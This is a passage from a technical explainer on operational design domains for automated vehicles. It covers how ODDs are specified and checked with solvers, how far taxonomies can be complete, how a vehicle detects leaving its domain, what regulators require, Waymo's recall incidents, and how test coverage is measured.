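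Restrictive mode is laborious because a blank ODD allows nothing, and the developer has to enter everything an ordinary journey includes, such as asphalt, daylight and road signs. One draft syntax in ASAM's concept paper reduces this work by giving every unmentioned attribute its default value. The obvious default for fog is none, but a road must have some surface and some level of light, and neither has an obvious default. Permissive mode suits a feature with a wide ODD and few exceptions, but it can produce absurd results. For example, an ODD that omits lane width would allow lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for most cars. ASAM therefore advises developers to state numerical limits in either mode.

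BSI's sample doesn't declare a mode, so its boundary depends on which mode the reader assumes. It mentions rainfall only in the exception about motorways. In restrictive mode, rain would be outside the ODD on every road and the exception would be pointless. In permissive mode, the feature could use A-roads in rain, as BSI presumably intended, but also in fog, deep snow and ice, because the sample doesn't mention those conditions. The ISO draft adds a third possible meaning for an omission. Depending on the format, developers may leave out attributes that are not relevant to their system, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing attribute is irrelevant or was forgotten.

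For a safety case, restrictive mode is the better choice because omissions are less dangerous. If a developer forgets to include street lights, the feature won't start on lit roads and customers will complain. If a developer working in permissive mode forgets to exclude fog, the feature will drive in fog, and the developer may not discover the omission until there is a crash.

The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" can mislead lawyers. ASAM points out that a sentence such as "the court allows act x" is permissive language in law, but an ODD built from such sentences is restrictive because it allows only what it lists.

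### When the taxonomy grows

The choice of mode also determines how a revision of the taxonomy affects the ODD. Let *A* be the set of all conditions that the taxonomy can describe and *E* the set that the developer has excluded. A permissive ODD is *A* \ *E*. If a new edition enlarges *A* to *A*′, the ODD becomes *A*′ \ *E*, and every new condition in *A*′ \ *A* enters it unless an existing exclusion covers it. This happens even though nobody has edited the ODD or decided that the system can handle those conditions.

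Air temperature, one of ISO's additions to BSI's taxonomy, is a realistic example. Suppose a developer wrote a permissive ODD from the main entries of PAS 1883 and later loaded it into software that uses ISO's taxonomy. The ODD would then admit −30 °C, even if the engineers had never tested the brakes or the sensors below freezing. A restrictive ODD would admit no temperature until the developer entered a range, so the feature would not start, but the developer would certainly notice.

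Restrictive mode does not fully remove the problem, because a new value can also enter through its parent. BSI's 2025 guide, for example, covers extensions to the attributes for vulnerable road users. If an ODD includes "vulnerable road users" as a whole, any type later added under that heading may also be included. ISO's parent rule arguably excludes later additions, because it refers to "predefined" sub-attributes. In ASAM's concept paper, however, sub-classes inherit automatically. The safest course is to record the exact edition of the taxonomy in the ODD and have an engineer review each change before moving to a new edition.

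### OpenODD, from concept paper to standard

ISO and ASAM have divided the work of writing these rules down. ASAM describes ISO 34503 as structured natural language for human readers, and OpenODD as a format mainly for computers that people should still be able to read. The OpenODD project began in August 2022 and built on the earlier concept paper.

The concept paper describes an ODD as a function that assigns true or false to every combination of attribute values, and compares it to a database query that returns all the permitted situations. It presents two draft syntaxes. In the first, which borrows from OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, the rule about wet motorways is `keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)`, where `=>` means "implies". The second is closer to English: `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`.

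Both were proposals, and the working group left the standardisation project to choose between them. Some of the paired examples do not match. In the example of a speed limit in heavy rain, one version permits speeds from 0 to 60 km/h and the other only speeds below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 is inside one ODD and outside the other. The concept paper also proposed optional extensions for coverage metrics and probabilities.

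The OpenODD 1.0.0 standard, which ASAM released in April 2025, starts from a data model instead of a single syntax. The model is independent of file format and defines how taxonomies and related concepts fit together. It is written in UML, a notation for diagrams of how the parts of a system relate. Developers use the taxonomy to write modular rules that include or exclude conditions. ASAM specifies how to represent the same content in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), in tables such as spreadsheets, and in OpenSCENARIO DSL, the current name of the scenario language that one of the draft syntaxes had borrowed from. ASAM does not list the English-like draft among these formats.

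This arrangement lets a safety manager edit a spreadsheet while a test engineer works with a YAML file of the same ODD. ASAM also provides for translation between human languages. Because the same model also describes a COD, the current conditions and the ODD can share the attribute names and units that software needs to compare them.

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, use a form of YAML that they have brought closer to OpenODD's but not yet fully aligned with it. In their style, the road and rain rules of the main-road feature would look roughly like this:

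```yaml
suitable_roads:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type:
      - motorway
      - a_road
    number_of_lanes: >= 2
    lane_width: >= 3.7 m

wet_motorway:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type:
      - motorway
    rainfall_rate: > 0 mm/h

main_road_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - suitable_roads
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - wet_motorway
```

The `suitable_roads` module requires all its conditions to hold, but if an attribute lists several values, any one of them is enough. The `wet_motorway` module describes the combination the manufacturer wants to exclude. The `main_road_odd` module admits whatever satisfies `suitable_roads` but not `wet_motorway`. If the manufacturer later decides to exclude A-roads in snow, it can describe that combination in a fourth module and add the module's name under `EXCLUDE_OR` in `main_road_odd`, without changing the other two modules.

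### Combining ODDs and comparing one with a city

A car with several features may need a combined description of all its ODDs. ASAM's concept paper combines the ODD of a highway feature, for sunny weather and speeds up to 130 km/h, with that of an urban feature, for sun or rain and speeds up to 50 km/h. The combined ODD keeps each speed range with its road type and allows rain only on urban roads. Merging the two ODDs attribute by attribute would instead allow 130 km/h on a highway in the rain. The checklist problem recurs here because a single checklist generally can't describe exactly the combinations that two checklists allow.

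Another example in the concept paper combines an ODD that excludes storms, one that allows at most light rain and one that excludes snow. The paper suggests a union as one way to combine them, but a union would allow a storm on any day without snow. The intended result is the intersection, which contains only the conditions that all three ODDs allow.

An ODD can be compared with stakeholders' requirements on the same principle. ISO recommends that developers do this before deployment, and ASAM works through an example in which the stakeholder is a city. ASAM calls the city's requirements a "City ODD", but in ISO's vocabulary they are a target operational domain (TOD).

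| Attribute | What the city expects | The vehicle's ODD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Traffic at up to 60 km/h | Own speed up to 50 km/h | None, if the car can cope with faster traffic |
| Traffic density | Low, medium or high | Low or medium | High density |
| Road users | All except lorries | All except cyclists | Cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, fog, rain or snow | Sun or rain | Fog and snow |
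| Slip roads | Present | Not mentioned | Depends on the mode |

ASAM concludes that the automated driving function must stay off in this city because of the gaps in density, road users and weather. It does not list slip roads as a gap, although they would be one in restrictive mode.

The speed entry shows why people have to agree on what an attribute means before a computer can compare its values. A program would report a gap because the range 0–60 does not fit inside 0–50. ASAM explains that there is no conflict, because the city's figure describes other traffic and the vehicle's figure describes the car itself. Both figures appear under the same attribute, "speed", and separate attributes would have prevented the false alarm.

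### Checking the rules with a solver

Once the rules are in a formal language, a program can check them. VeriODD, a tool from Clausthal University of Technology, translates an ODD from YAML into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas true. VeriODD passes the formulas to the solver Z3, which returns "SAT" if such values exist and "UNSAT" if not.

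VeriODD performs two checks. The consistency check tests whether any situation could satisfy the ODD. An ODD that requires a motorway and also excludes motorways would fail. The conformance check tests whether the current conditions are compatible with the ODD.

Rafie and colleagues demonstrate the conformance check with a parking assistant. Its ODD requires a parking space that is longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow on the surface and are also on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. In the example, the space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. Z3 returns UNSAT for the complete ODD, so the car is outside it. If the user selects only the module of supported conditions, Z3 returns SAT, because the length and the curve are both acceptable. Checking a module separately in this way helps an engineer find the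 rule responsible.

The parking example is also permissive about surfaces. It excludes puddles and snow but not ice, so a space on an icy shoulder would satisfy the formulas. The omission is presumably unintended, but the solver cannot detect it because it creates no contradiction.

Missing data creates a similar problem. If the car has detected snow but has no data on whether the space is on the shoulder, Z3 can pick any location that makes the formulas true, and will return SAT. That result means only that the car could be inside the ODD. To establish that it must be inside, the engineer should use the solver to check whether the same data could be true *outside* the ODD, and accept only UNSAT. The same method would work for the city comparison, with a solver searching for a situation that the city requires and the vehicle's ODD excludes.

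Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests of the translation, comparing each output with an expected one, and also tried VeriODD on confidential material from a vehicle manufacturer. To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 sets of current conditions against an ODD with 6 variables and another with 1,000. The total time, from translation to the solver's result, grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets. This is encouraging for engineers who want to sort large libraries of recordings, but it is weaker evidence about use on the road, where the longest delay for a single check matters most.

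A car may not need to evaluate every rule itself. The NDS Association, which develops a standard for digital maps in cars, describes a system in which a server evaluates data from infrastructure and vehicle fleets, with human supervision where necessary, and marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED. The car uses these marks to decide whether the feature may be active. For the main-road feature, the server would mark a motorway PROHIBITED when rain began there. This makes the car's task much simpler, but the accuracy of the mark depends on the server's latest weather information.

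A set of rules can pass a consistency check and still contain mistakes, because it only has to permit one situation. According to its description, one of ASAM's draft examples should allow a car to drive at up to 80 km/h, reduced to 40 km/h in heavy fog. In the English-like syntax, one line rules out speeds above 40 km/h in heavy fog, and the next allows lower speeds *except* in heavy fog. Together, these lines forbid driving in heavy fog at any speed. The rules are still consistent because they allow the car to drive on a clear day. An engineer would find the mistake by testing a case with a known answer, such as driving at 30 km/h in heavy fog, which should be allowed.

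Even if the rules match the designers' intentions exactly, the solver checks only the rules. The formulas don't describe how well the car drives, so the solver would return the same answers for the main-road feature if the car's cameras failed in every rain shower.

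## What do the attribute lists leave out, and can a vehicle tell when it has left its domain?

A solver can only check conditions that are in the taxonomy. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition covers everything a vehicle may meet, as does ASAM in its concept paper for OpenODD.

### Complete with respect to what?

ASAM distinguishes between absolute and relative completeness of an ODD. An ODD would be absolutely complete if further investigation could reveal nothing new about the operating conditions. ASAM considers this impossible because nobody can specify every aspect of an open world in advance. An ODD is relatively complete if it covers everything in a chosen reference, such as the taxonomy in ISO 34503. A developer can achieve this by placing every value of every attribute inside or outside the ODD. Restrictive or permissive mode does this automatically for anything the developer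 doesn't mention.

Suppose a small taxonomy has only three attributes: road type, rainfall and light. The ODD of the dry-motorway feature is complete relative to that taxonomy if it admits only motorways in daylight without rain. But none of the three attributes can describe spilled gravel covering the motorway.

The software has no field for gravel on the road, just as it has none for wildfire smoke. A clear motorway and the same motorway covered in gravel have identical entries, so any check must return the same result for both. Fixing this requires someone to recognise the gap and add a new attribute. Until then, any risk estimate built on the list also leaves out the gravel.

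Relative completeness is still worth having. A program can verify it, and it catches the ordinary mistake of forgetting about fog.

The target operational domain (TOD) can likewise mean either a city's written requirements or the city itself. An ODD can cover everything in the written requirements, because they are a finite list, but the city will always contain something that neither the ODD nor the requirements include. ISO asks for risk mitigation wherever the TOD is larger than the ODD, which is always the case when the TOD is a real place.

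### What the critics would add

In 2019, the year before BSI published its taxonomy, Koopman and Fratrik criticised typical ODD descriptions as too simple in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*. Their example was a 2017 list from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which named road types, geography, speed and weather and put everything else under "other domain constraints". On the projects they had worked on, this "other" category was long and hard to fill in without experience. Their own list includes local customs for negotiating right of way, blue stop signs, the freshness of map data and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. It also covers objects and events such as funeral processions, low-flying aircraft, and a bouncing drinks can that a sensor might mistake for an obstacle.

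A defender of the standards could answer that a funeral procession belongs in a scenario, since it is something road users do. Koopman and Fratrik would not object, because they put objects and events on a separate axis from the ODD. Their other two axes cover the vehicle's manoeuvres and its handling of faults. They want developers to ensure that the system copes with every combination of the four or to declare that combination out of scope. With only 20 items on each axis, there would be 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations.

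They also warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a large fleet will often encounter unlikely events. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Over that distance, an event that happens once every million miles would have happened about a hundred times.

BSI's taxonomy fills some of the gaps with entries for road works and connectivity, and a developer who names a country under "regions or states" also takes on that country's traffic law. The taxonomy has no obvious place for the age of the map, though an out-of-date map can mislead a car on a road that otherwise meets every condition. Koopman and Fratrik call their own list almost certainly incomplete, and add that even a system that handled every item correctly might fail on some combination of them. But they expect that many vehicles with a limited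 ODD can ignore much of the list.

Adding detail can also make an ODD too large to work with, as Hawkins warns in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York. He suggests starting with a coarse description and refining an element only where the detail affects the vehicle. For instance, if a camera performs poorly in low sun, the ODD needs more detail about light. He finds it reassuring that the published lists overlap so much, although none of them guarantees completeness. The overlap is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because the lists are not independent. AVSC borrowed from NHTSA's report, and ISO drew on BSI's taxonomy.

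Ali Shakeri's objection to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, is also relevant to completeness. If the attributes describe an operational domain, a missing attribute is a gap in the description of the world and affects every manufacturer who uses the taxonomy, whereas a condition missing from a single ODD affects only that ODD's manufacturer.

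Shakeri's own formal model has the same difficulty. He describes the operational domain as the attributes of the physical surroundings, but his mathematics defines it as the set of all combinations of values of the attributes the modeller has selected. He acknowledges that the selection depends on the level of detail, and that one standard might include asphalt type while another omits it. The formal domain is therefore complete by construction, but only in ASAM's relative sense.

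In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that the conditions that cause a neural network to fail may not match any of the terms people use to describe the domain, such as fog, rain and road layout, because the network processes arrays of numbers. In their example, an image recognition model labels street art on a building as a bus, an error that no weather attribute would have predicted. They fear that testing organised around human categories will lead to false confidence, and they want engineers to probe the trained network to find out where it works.

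They admit they do not know how feasible this is, and the result would have to be translated back into human terms before a safety engineer could use it. Their procedure also starts from the human description, which engineers need in order to design the network at all. The proposal therefore adds to an ODD rather than replacing it. Still, it exposes an assumption behind every such taxonomy, that situations with the same entries are about equally hard for the machine.

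### Conditions inside the vehicle

The main hierarchy in ISO 34503 describes the vehicle's surroundings and, under "subject vehicle", a few facts about how the vehicle moves. It has no branch for mud on a camera, worn tyres or a driver who has fallen asleep. ISO covers the inside of the vehicle only in an annex on operational design conditions, which it treats as separate from the ODD.

Keeping the vehicle's own condition separate from its external operating conditions makes an ODD easier to compare with a TOD. A city can state which roads and weather a shuttle must handle, but it has no use for an entry about the shuttle's tyres.

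The separation is artificial, however, when the decision is whether to keep driving. Koopman and Fratrik list accumulated ice, salt spray and smashed insects among the things that degrade sensors, and uneven loads among those that change handling. A car with an obscured camera may be on a dry motorway at noon, well inside its ODD, and unable to drive there. At level 3, the readiness of the person in the driver's seat matters just as much. A safety case has to include these conditions even though a developer can conform to ISO's taxonomy without mentioning them.

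### Detecting an exit

An ODD exit occurs when current conditions no longer satisfy the ODD. According to Hawkins, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the ODD, detects an exit, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by achieving a minimal risk condition. ISO calls the manoeuvre used to achieve that condition, such as pulling over and stopping, a minimal risk manoeuvre.

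Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the current operational domain (COD), as measured by the vehicle's sensors, satisfies the ODD specification. This check can fail because the measurements can be wrong. Let *c* be the true conditions, *ĉ* the measured ones and *O* the ODD. If *c* ∉ *O* but *ĉ* ∈ *O*, the car has left its ODD without detecting it. If *c* ∈ *O* but *ĉ* ∉ *O*, it will hand over control or stop unnecessarily. A stricter monitor will generally miss fewer exits but cause more needless stops.

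Some attributes are easy for a car to measure. It can work out the height of the sun from its clock and position, and read the road type from a map. Other conditions are harder to detect. Shakeri notes that a car may have no detector for smoke. It may also be unable to detect ice until its tyres slip. If a rainfall limit is based on one-minute averages from a roadside gauge, a moving car can't measure that quantity directly, so its software has to infer it, perhaps from drops on the windscreen. Fog can degrade the camera that is supposed to detect it. Shakeri adds that techniques for measuring the conditions remain largely unstandardised.

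A car's sensors may also give little warning that it is about to leave its domain. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 306 metres in ten seconds. If its camera detects that the lane markings disappear 100 metres ahead, it has just over three seconds before it gets there. A ten-second warning to the driver would have to come from a map, a forecast or another vehicle.

BSI's taxonomy has an entry for road works, so a developer can exclude them, but the exclusion has no effect if the software doesn't recognise them. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone,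 had given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a monitoring failure, but no ODD check would have caught the second, which is a driving error.

Waymo recalled 3,871 systems. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in one, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance, so that it relies less on the car's own sensors. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars drove into another construction zone, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The following week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended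 freeway rides in every market where it had offered them.

### What regulators require

ISO 34503 sets no monitoring requirements, but the European type-approval rules that a vehicle must meet before sale do. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to automated lane keeping, a level 3 feature much like the dry-motorway feature. The system must recognise all situations in which it has to return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare these types of situation. When the system can plan for an event, it must alert the driver early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. If the driver ignores an ordinary request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre.

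The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to alert. It requires the system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, anticipate leaving it, and respond when a condition no longer holds. The manufacturer must define those boundaries in measurable terms.

Both regulations require a result and leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Read literally, "all situations" would require absolute completeness, which no manufacturer could demonstrate. The duty to declare types of situation makes the rule workable because an assessor can test the system against a declared list. However, an assessor who relies on the list will also miss any situations it omits.

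In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States can restrict operation, as California did. Such a restriction limits where the cars may drive but does not by itself change the ODD, which depends on the manufacturer's design.

### Dark signals, school buses and floods

When a robotaxi gets into trouble, the taxonomy may have lacked the condition it encountered, the ODD may have excluded that condition, or the vehicle may have badly handled a condition the ODD allowed. Outsiders have to infer Waymo's ODD from its statements and recall filings, so whether the ODD excluded the condition is the hardest of these to judge.

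On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. BSI's taxonomy records whether a junction has traffic lights but has no evident entry for lights that have lost power. That gap did little harm here because Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, though, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds, and so many did this at once that the requests backed up and the delays added to the congestion. The *San Francisco Chronicle* later put the number of stalled vehicles at 1,600.

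Each car had correctly recognised a situation that it could handle, but the human operators did not have enough capacity to answer. That capacity is a property of the whole fleet on a particular day, so an ODD written for one vehicle at one junction has no attribute for it. Even ISO's annex, which concerns the inside of the vehicle, does not fit it well. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

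The school bus incidents are a clearer case of bad handling. American drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars stopped or began to stop, then moved off too early. The software had calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and prioritized clearing the path. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

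BSI's taxonomy can list a school bus as a type of road user, and a scenario can describe its extended stop arm. Nothing suggests that Waymo had excluded either from its ODD. The feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. An ODD statement could have stayed the same while the car's behaviour within that domain got worse.

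Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. According to The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents came after the correction.

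Flooding is harder to classify. BSI lists it as a condition of the road surface, which would make deep water a reason to leave the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik list floods among temporary obstacles, which a car should stop for or avoid during normal driving. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault lay in the car's response, since the taxonomy included flooding and the sensors detected the water.

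Waymo's interim remedy, however, was to narrow the domain. On the same day, it changed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road, using weather controls and map changes. This follows Hawkins's advice to restrict the conditions further when a developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe within them. The new limits depend on location and weather instead of the depth of water ahead, which is hard to judge from a moving car. As a result, the cars will sometimes avoid roads that turn out to be dry.

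Seven months later, streets in San Francisco flooded, and several Waymos stopped at the water. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local reports. One car blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street, and other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get around it. Another stopped on Fell Street, and remote staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day, but only after stopped cars were already obstructing traffic.

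These cars stopped, which the one in San Antonio had failed to do. But a car stopped in a live lane beside rising water is a poor example of a minimal risk condition, even if it is stable and stationary. Koopman told Fortune (2025) after the power cut that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure. That is reasonable for a single car with a hard shoulder to use. On a flooded city street, the fleet would have needed a weather limit that took effect before the first car reached the water.

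## What does it mean to say that tests cover an operational design domain?

Developers try to test a system throughout its ODD so that they find failures in testing rather than on the road. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the ODD, which "shall be performed to analyse the test space coverage". The requirement sets no minimum percentage, so a developer can meet it even if the comparison shows that the tests cover only a tenth of the ODD.

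ISO 34502, the companion standard on evaluating safety with scenarios, is written for motorways and similar roads. In it, ISO (2022) asks for a representative set of tests "to argue a sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", again without a number for "sufficient". The criteria for ending the tests are part of the developer's own safety test objectives. In a newer standard, ISO 34505, ISO (2025) includes a clause on evaluating coverage after testing, but this clause contains recommendations, whereas most of the others contain requirements. It bases coverage on the tests as executed, so if engineers plan a track test in heavy rain and the rain stops, the test covers a wet road in dry weather.

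There seems to be no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage outside the standards either. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes several ways to measure coverage and leaves suitable thresholds to future work. A threshold would mean little until developers and regulators agreed on what to count, since the same tests can cover all of an ODD by one measure and almost none of it by another.

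### From every value to every cell

De Gelder and colleagues, following earlier work by Alexander and colleagues, say that a useful measure of coverage should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails the first condition because there is no total to divide it by. Rainfall in millimetres per hour has a similar problem because it can take infinitely many values. Developers therefore sort the values of each continuous attribute into a few classes, such as BSI's rainfall bands, and treat each class as one value. A cell is then a combination of one value for each attribute.

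Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with four values each, and conditions stay constant during a test, so each test uses one combination of values. In the weakest sense, tests cover the ODD if every value occurs in at least one test. In a stronger sense, they cover it if every pair of values from two different attributes occurs together in at least one test. Tests that include every value may have low sun only on dry roads, and so miss the glare from a wet road. Tests that include every pair would have low sun on a wet road, but they could still miss the three-value combination of low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings.

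The general form is *t*-way coverage, in which every combination of *t* values from different attributes occurs in some test. With *k* attributes of *v* values each, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ such combinations, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes out of *k*. For pairs in the example, that is 45 × 16 = 720. When *t* = *k*, each combination is a complete cell. The strictest definition of coverage in common use requires some minimum number of tests in every cell.

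| What the tests must reach | Number to reach | Number in one test | Tests needed, at least | Share reached by a set of 28 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 40 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| Every pair | 720 | 45 | 16 | 100% |
| Every triple | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | At most 44% |
| Every cell | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |
| Every cell ten times | 1,048,576 | 1 | 10,485,760 | 0% |

The minimum of 16 tests for pairs comes from dividing the 720 pairs by the 45 in each test, and it is slightly too low. Sixteen tests would have to contain every pair exactly once. Each value would then occur in four tests, so any given test would share each of its ten values with three others. No two tests could share two values, because that would repeat a pair, so there would have to be 30 other tests, but there are only 15.

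However, 28 tests are enough. Sixteen can cover all the pairs among the first five attributes. If each of the other five attributes is given the same value as a different one of the first five, the only missing pairs are those in which an attribute and its copy differ, and 12 more tests can cover these. The last column of the table shows this set's coverage. A coverage percentage is nearly useless without a definition, because a developer could truthfully report either 100% or 0.003% for the same 28 tests.

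Running ten tests in every cell would take about 20 years at one test a minute, which is impractical on a test track. A thousand simulators running in parallel could finish in just over a week. Real taxonomies are larger than this example, though. BSI's has twelve branches, most of which contain several attributes, and each additional attribute with four values multiplies the number of cells by four.

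For this reason, software testers usually settle for a small *t*. In *Measuring Combinatorial Coverage of System State-space for IV&V*, Kuhn and Kacker (2012) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write that the full set of configurations is generally impossible to cover to any significant level. They cite evidence that software failures tend to involve only a few interacting factors. If no failure needs more than three, covering every triple will trigger every failure at least once, with a small fraction of the tests needed to cover every cell.

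This is less clearly true of a car. A conventional program often fails because of a branch in its code that depends on two or three settings. A neural network that reads camera images has no such branches, and Ryan and McDermid's mislabelled street art, described in the previous section, was not a combination of listed attributes. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) claim only that ideas from combinatorial testing can add confidence in autonomous systems.

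### Combinations that cannot or may not occur

The denominator of a coverage percentage should also count only combinations inside the ODD. Suppose one of the ten attributes is road type, with "motorway" among its values, and another is rainfall, with the values none, light, moderate and heavy. The rule "no motorways in rain" then excludes three pairs and leaves 717. Each excluded pair occurs in 4⁸ = 65,536 cells, so the rule also removes 196,608 cells, nearly a fifth of the total, and leaves 851,968. If the developer kept the old denominators, tests inside the ODD could reach at most 99.6% of pairs and 81% of cells.

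Rules can also combine to exclude pairs that none of them mentions. Suppose an ODD allows toll plazas only on motorways and excludes motorways in rain. Toll plazas in rain are then outside the ODD too. A solver like the one VeriODD uses can find these pairs. The engineer uses it to search for a situation inside the ODD that contains both a toll plaza and rain, and removes the pair from the count if none exists (UNSAT).

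Coverage also depends on the ODD's mode. If the ODD has no entry for fog, full coverage requires tests in fog when the mode is permissive but not when it is restrictive.

Some combinations, such as heavy snowfall at 30 °C, are physically impossible and need no tests. A motorway in the rain is outside the example ODD but possible, so it still needs tests. Those tests should be counted separately, because mixing them with tests inside the ODD would make both results harder to interpret.

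The difficult cases are combinations that seem unlikely but not impossible. De Gelder and colleagues mention that another vehicle is far less likely to cut in on a single-lane road, and they doubt that full coverage is always necessary. This is reasonable, but excluding combinations gives the developer an easy way to raise the score. If tests reach 600 of 720 pairs, coverage is 83%. If the developer then declares 100 of the missing pairs impossible, coverage rises to 97% with no new tests. Koopman and Fratrik's warning about unlikely events in large fleets applies here, so a coverage report should list the combinations it leaves out and give a reason for each.

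### Counting tests or giving them a width

ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD describes two methods for measuring how well a set of scenarios covers an ODD. One is to divide each continuous attribute into classes and count the tests in each resulting bin. Software monitors the conditions while a scenario runs, so a drive that starts in the dry and ends in rain counts toward two bins. The developer sets a minimum count per bin (ASAM's example is ten) and reports the percentage of bins that meet it. ASAM also allows the developer to weight the bins, for instance by how often each occurs.

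For the other method, ASAM suggests giving each scenario a width, the range of neighbouring values it can reasonably represent, instead of using fixed classes. A single test happens at one exact speed, in one exact rainfall, and so on, so without a width it is only a thin line through a space of many dimensions. In ASAM's example, a test at 50 km/h represents every speed from 40 to 60 km/h. The covered region is the union of all these widened scenarios.

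The dry-motorway feature works at up to 110 km/h. Considering speed alone, if each test stands for speeds within 10 km/h of the one tested, tests at 50 and 80 km/h cover 40–60 and 70–90 km/h, which is 40 of the 110 km/h, or 36%. If the engineers decide that each test can stand for speeds within 20 km/h, the same two tests cover 30–100 km/h, or 64%. Choosing a width therefore means assuming that the feature behaves in much the same way throughout the range each test stands for, and that assumption needs evidence.

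Letting each scenario stand for a wide range of values does not remove the problem of many dimensions either. A scenario that stands for a fifth of the range of each of ten attributes covers 0.2¹⁰ of the whole space, about one ten-millionth. Filling the space would take nearly ten million such scenarios, even if none overlapped.

ASAM proposes expressing the covered region as a percentage using intersection over union, a ratio that engineers also use to score object detection in images. If *S* is the region the tests cover and *O* is the ODD, the ratio is |*S* ∩ *O*| / |*S* ∪ *O*|, where the bars stand for size. It equals 1 only when the two regions match exactly.

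This is a good way to compare two ODDs but a poor measure of coverage, because tests outside the ODD can lower the score. If engineers add a test at 115 km/h to check that the feature stays off, and each test covers 10 km/h either side, the new test covers 105–125 km/h, including 5 km/h of the ODD that no other test had reached. The intersection grows from 40 to 45, but the union grows from 110 to 125, so the ratio falls from 36.4% to 36.0%. Dividing by the size of the ODD alone, |*S* ∩ *O*| / |*O*|, gives 41%. That seems the better choice, since ISO wants developers to run tests outside the ODD and the metric should not discourage them.

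*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews a similar proposal by Glasmacher and colleagues. They represent each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid in the space of scenario parameters, such as initial speed and deceleration, and measure the total volume the ellipsoids fill. They then fit a curve to the growth of that volume as recordings accumulate, estimate where it would level off, and use that limit as the denominator for coverage. This avoids having to define the whole space in advance, but only an infinite amount of data would produce 100% coverage, and the estimate can only reflect the kinds of driving that somebody has recorded.

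### Scoring one attribute at a time

ASAM also sketches a simpler calculation that computes the overlap ratio separately for each attribute and combines the results with weights. It is quick and identifies attributes with missing values, but it fails whenever the ODD contains a conditional rule.

Only the main-road feature's rules on roads and rain matter here. The feature may use A-roads in any weather but motorways only in the dry, so its ODD has three cells: dry motorways, dry A-roads and wet A-roads. The table compares two possible pairs of tests.

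| Tests | Ratio for road type | Ratio for rain | ODD cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry motorway, wet A-road | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| Wet motorway, dry A-road | 100% | 100% | 1 of 3 |

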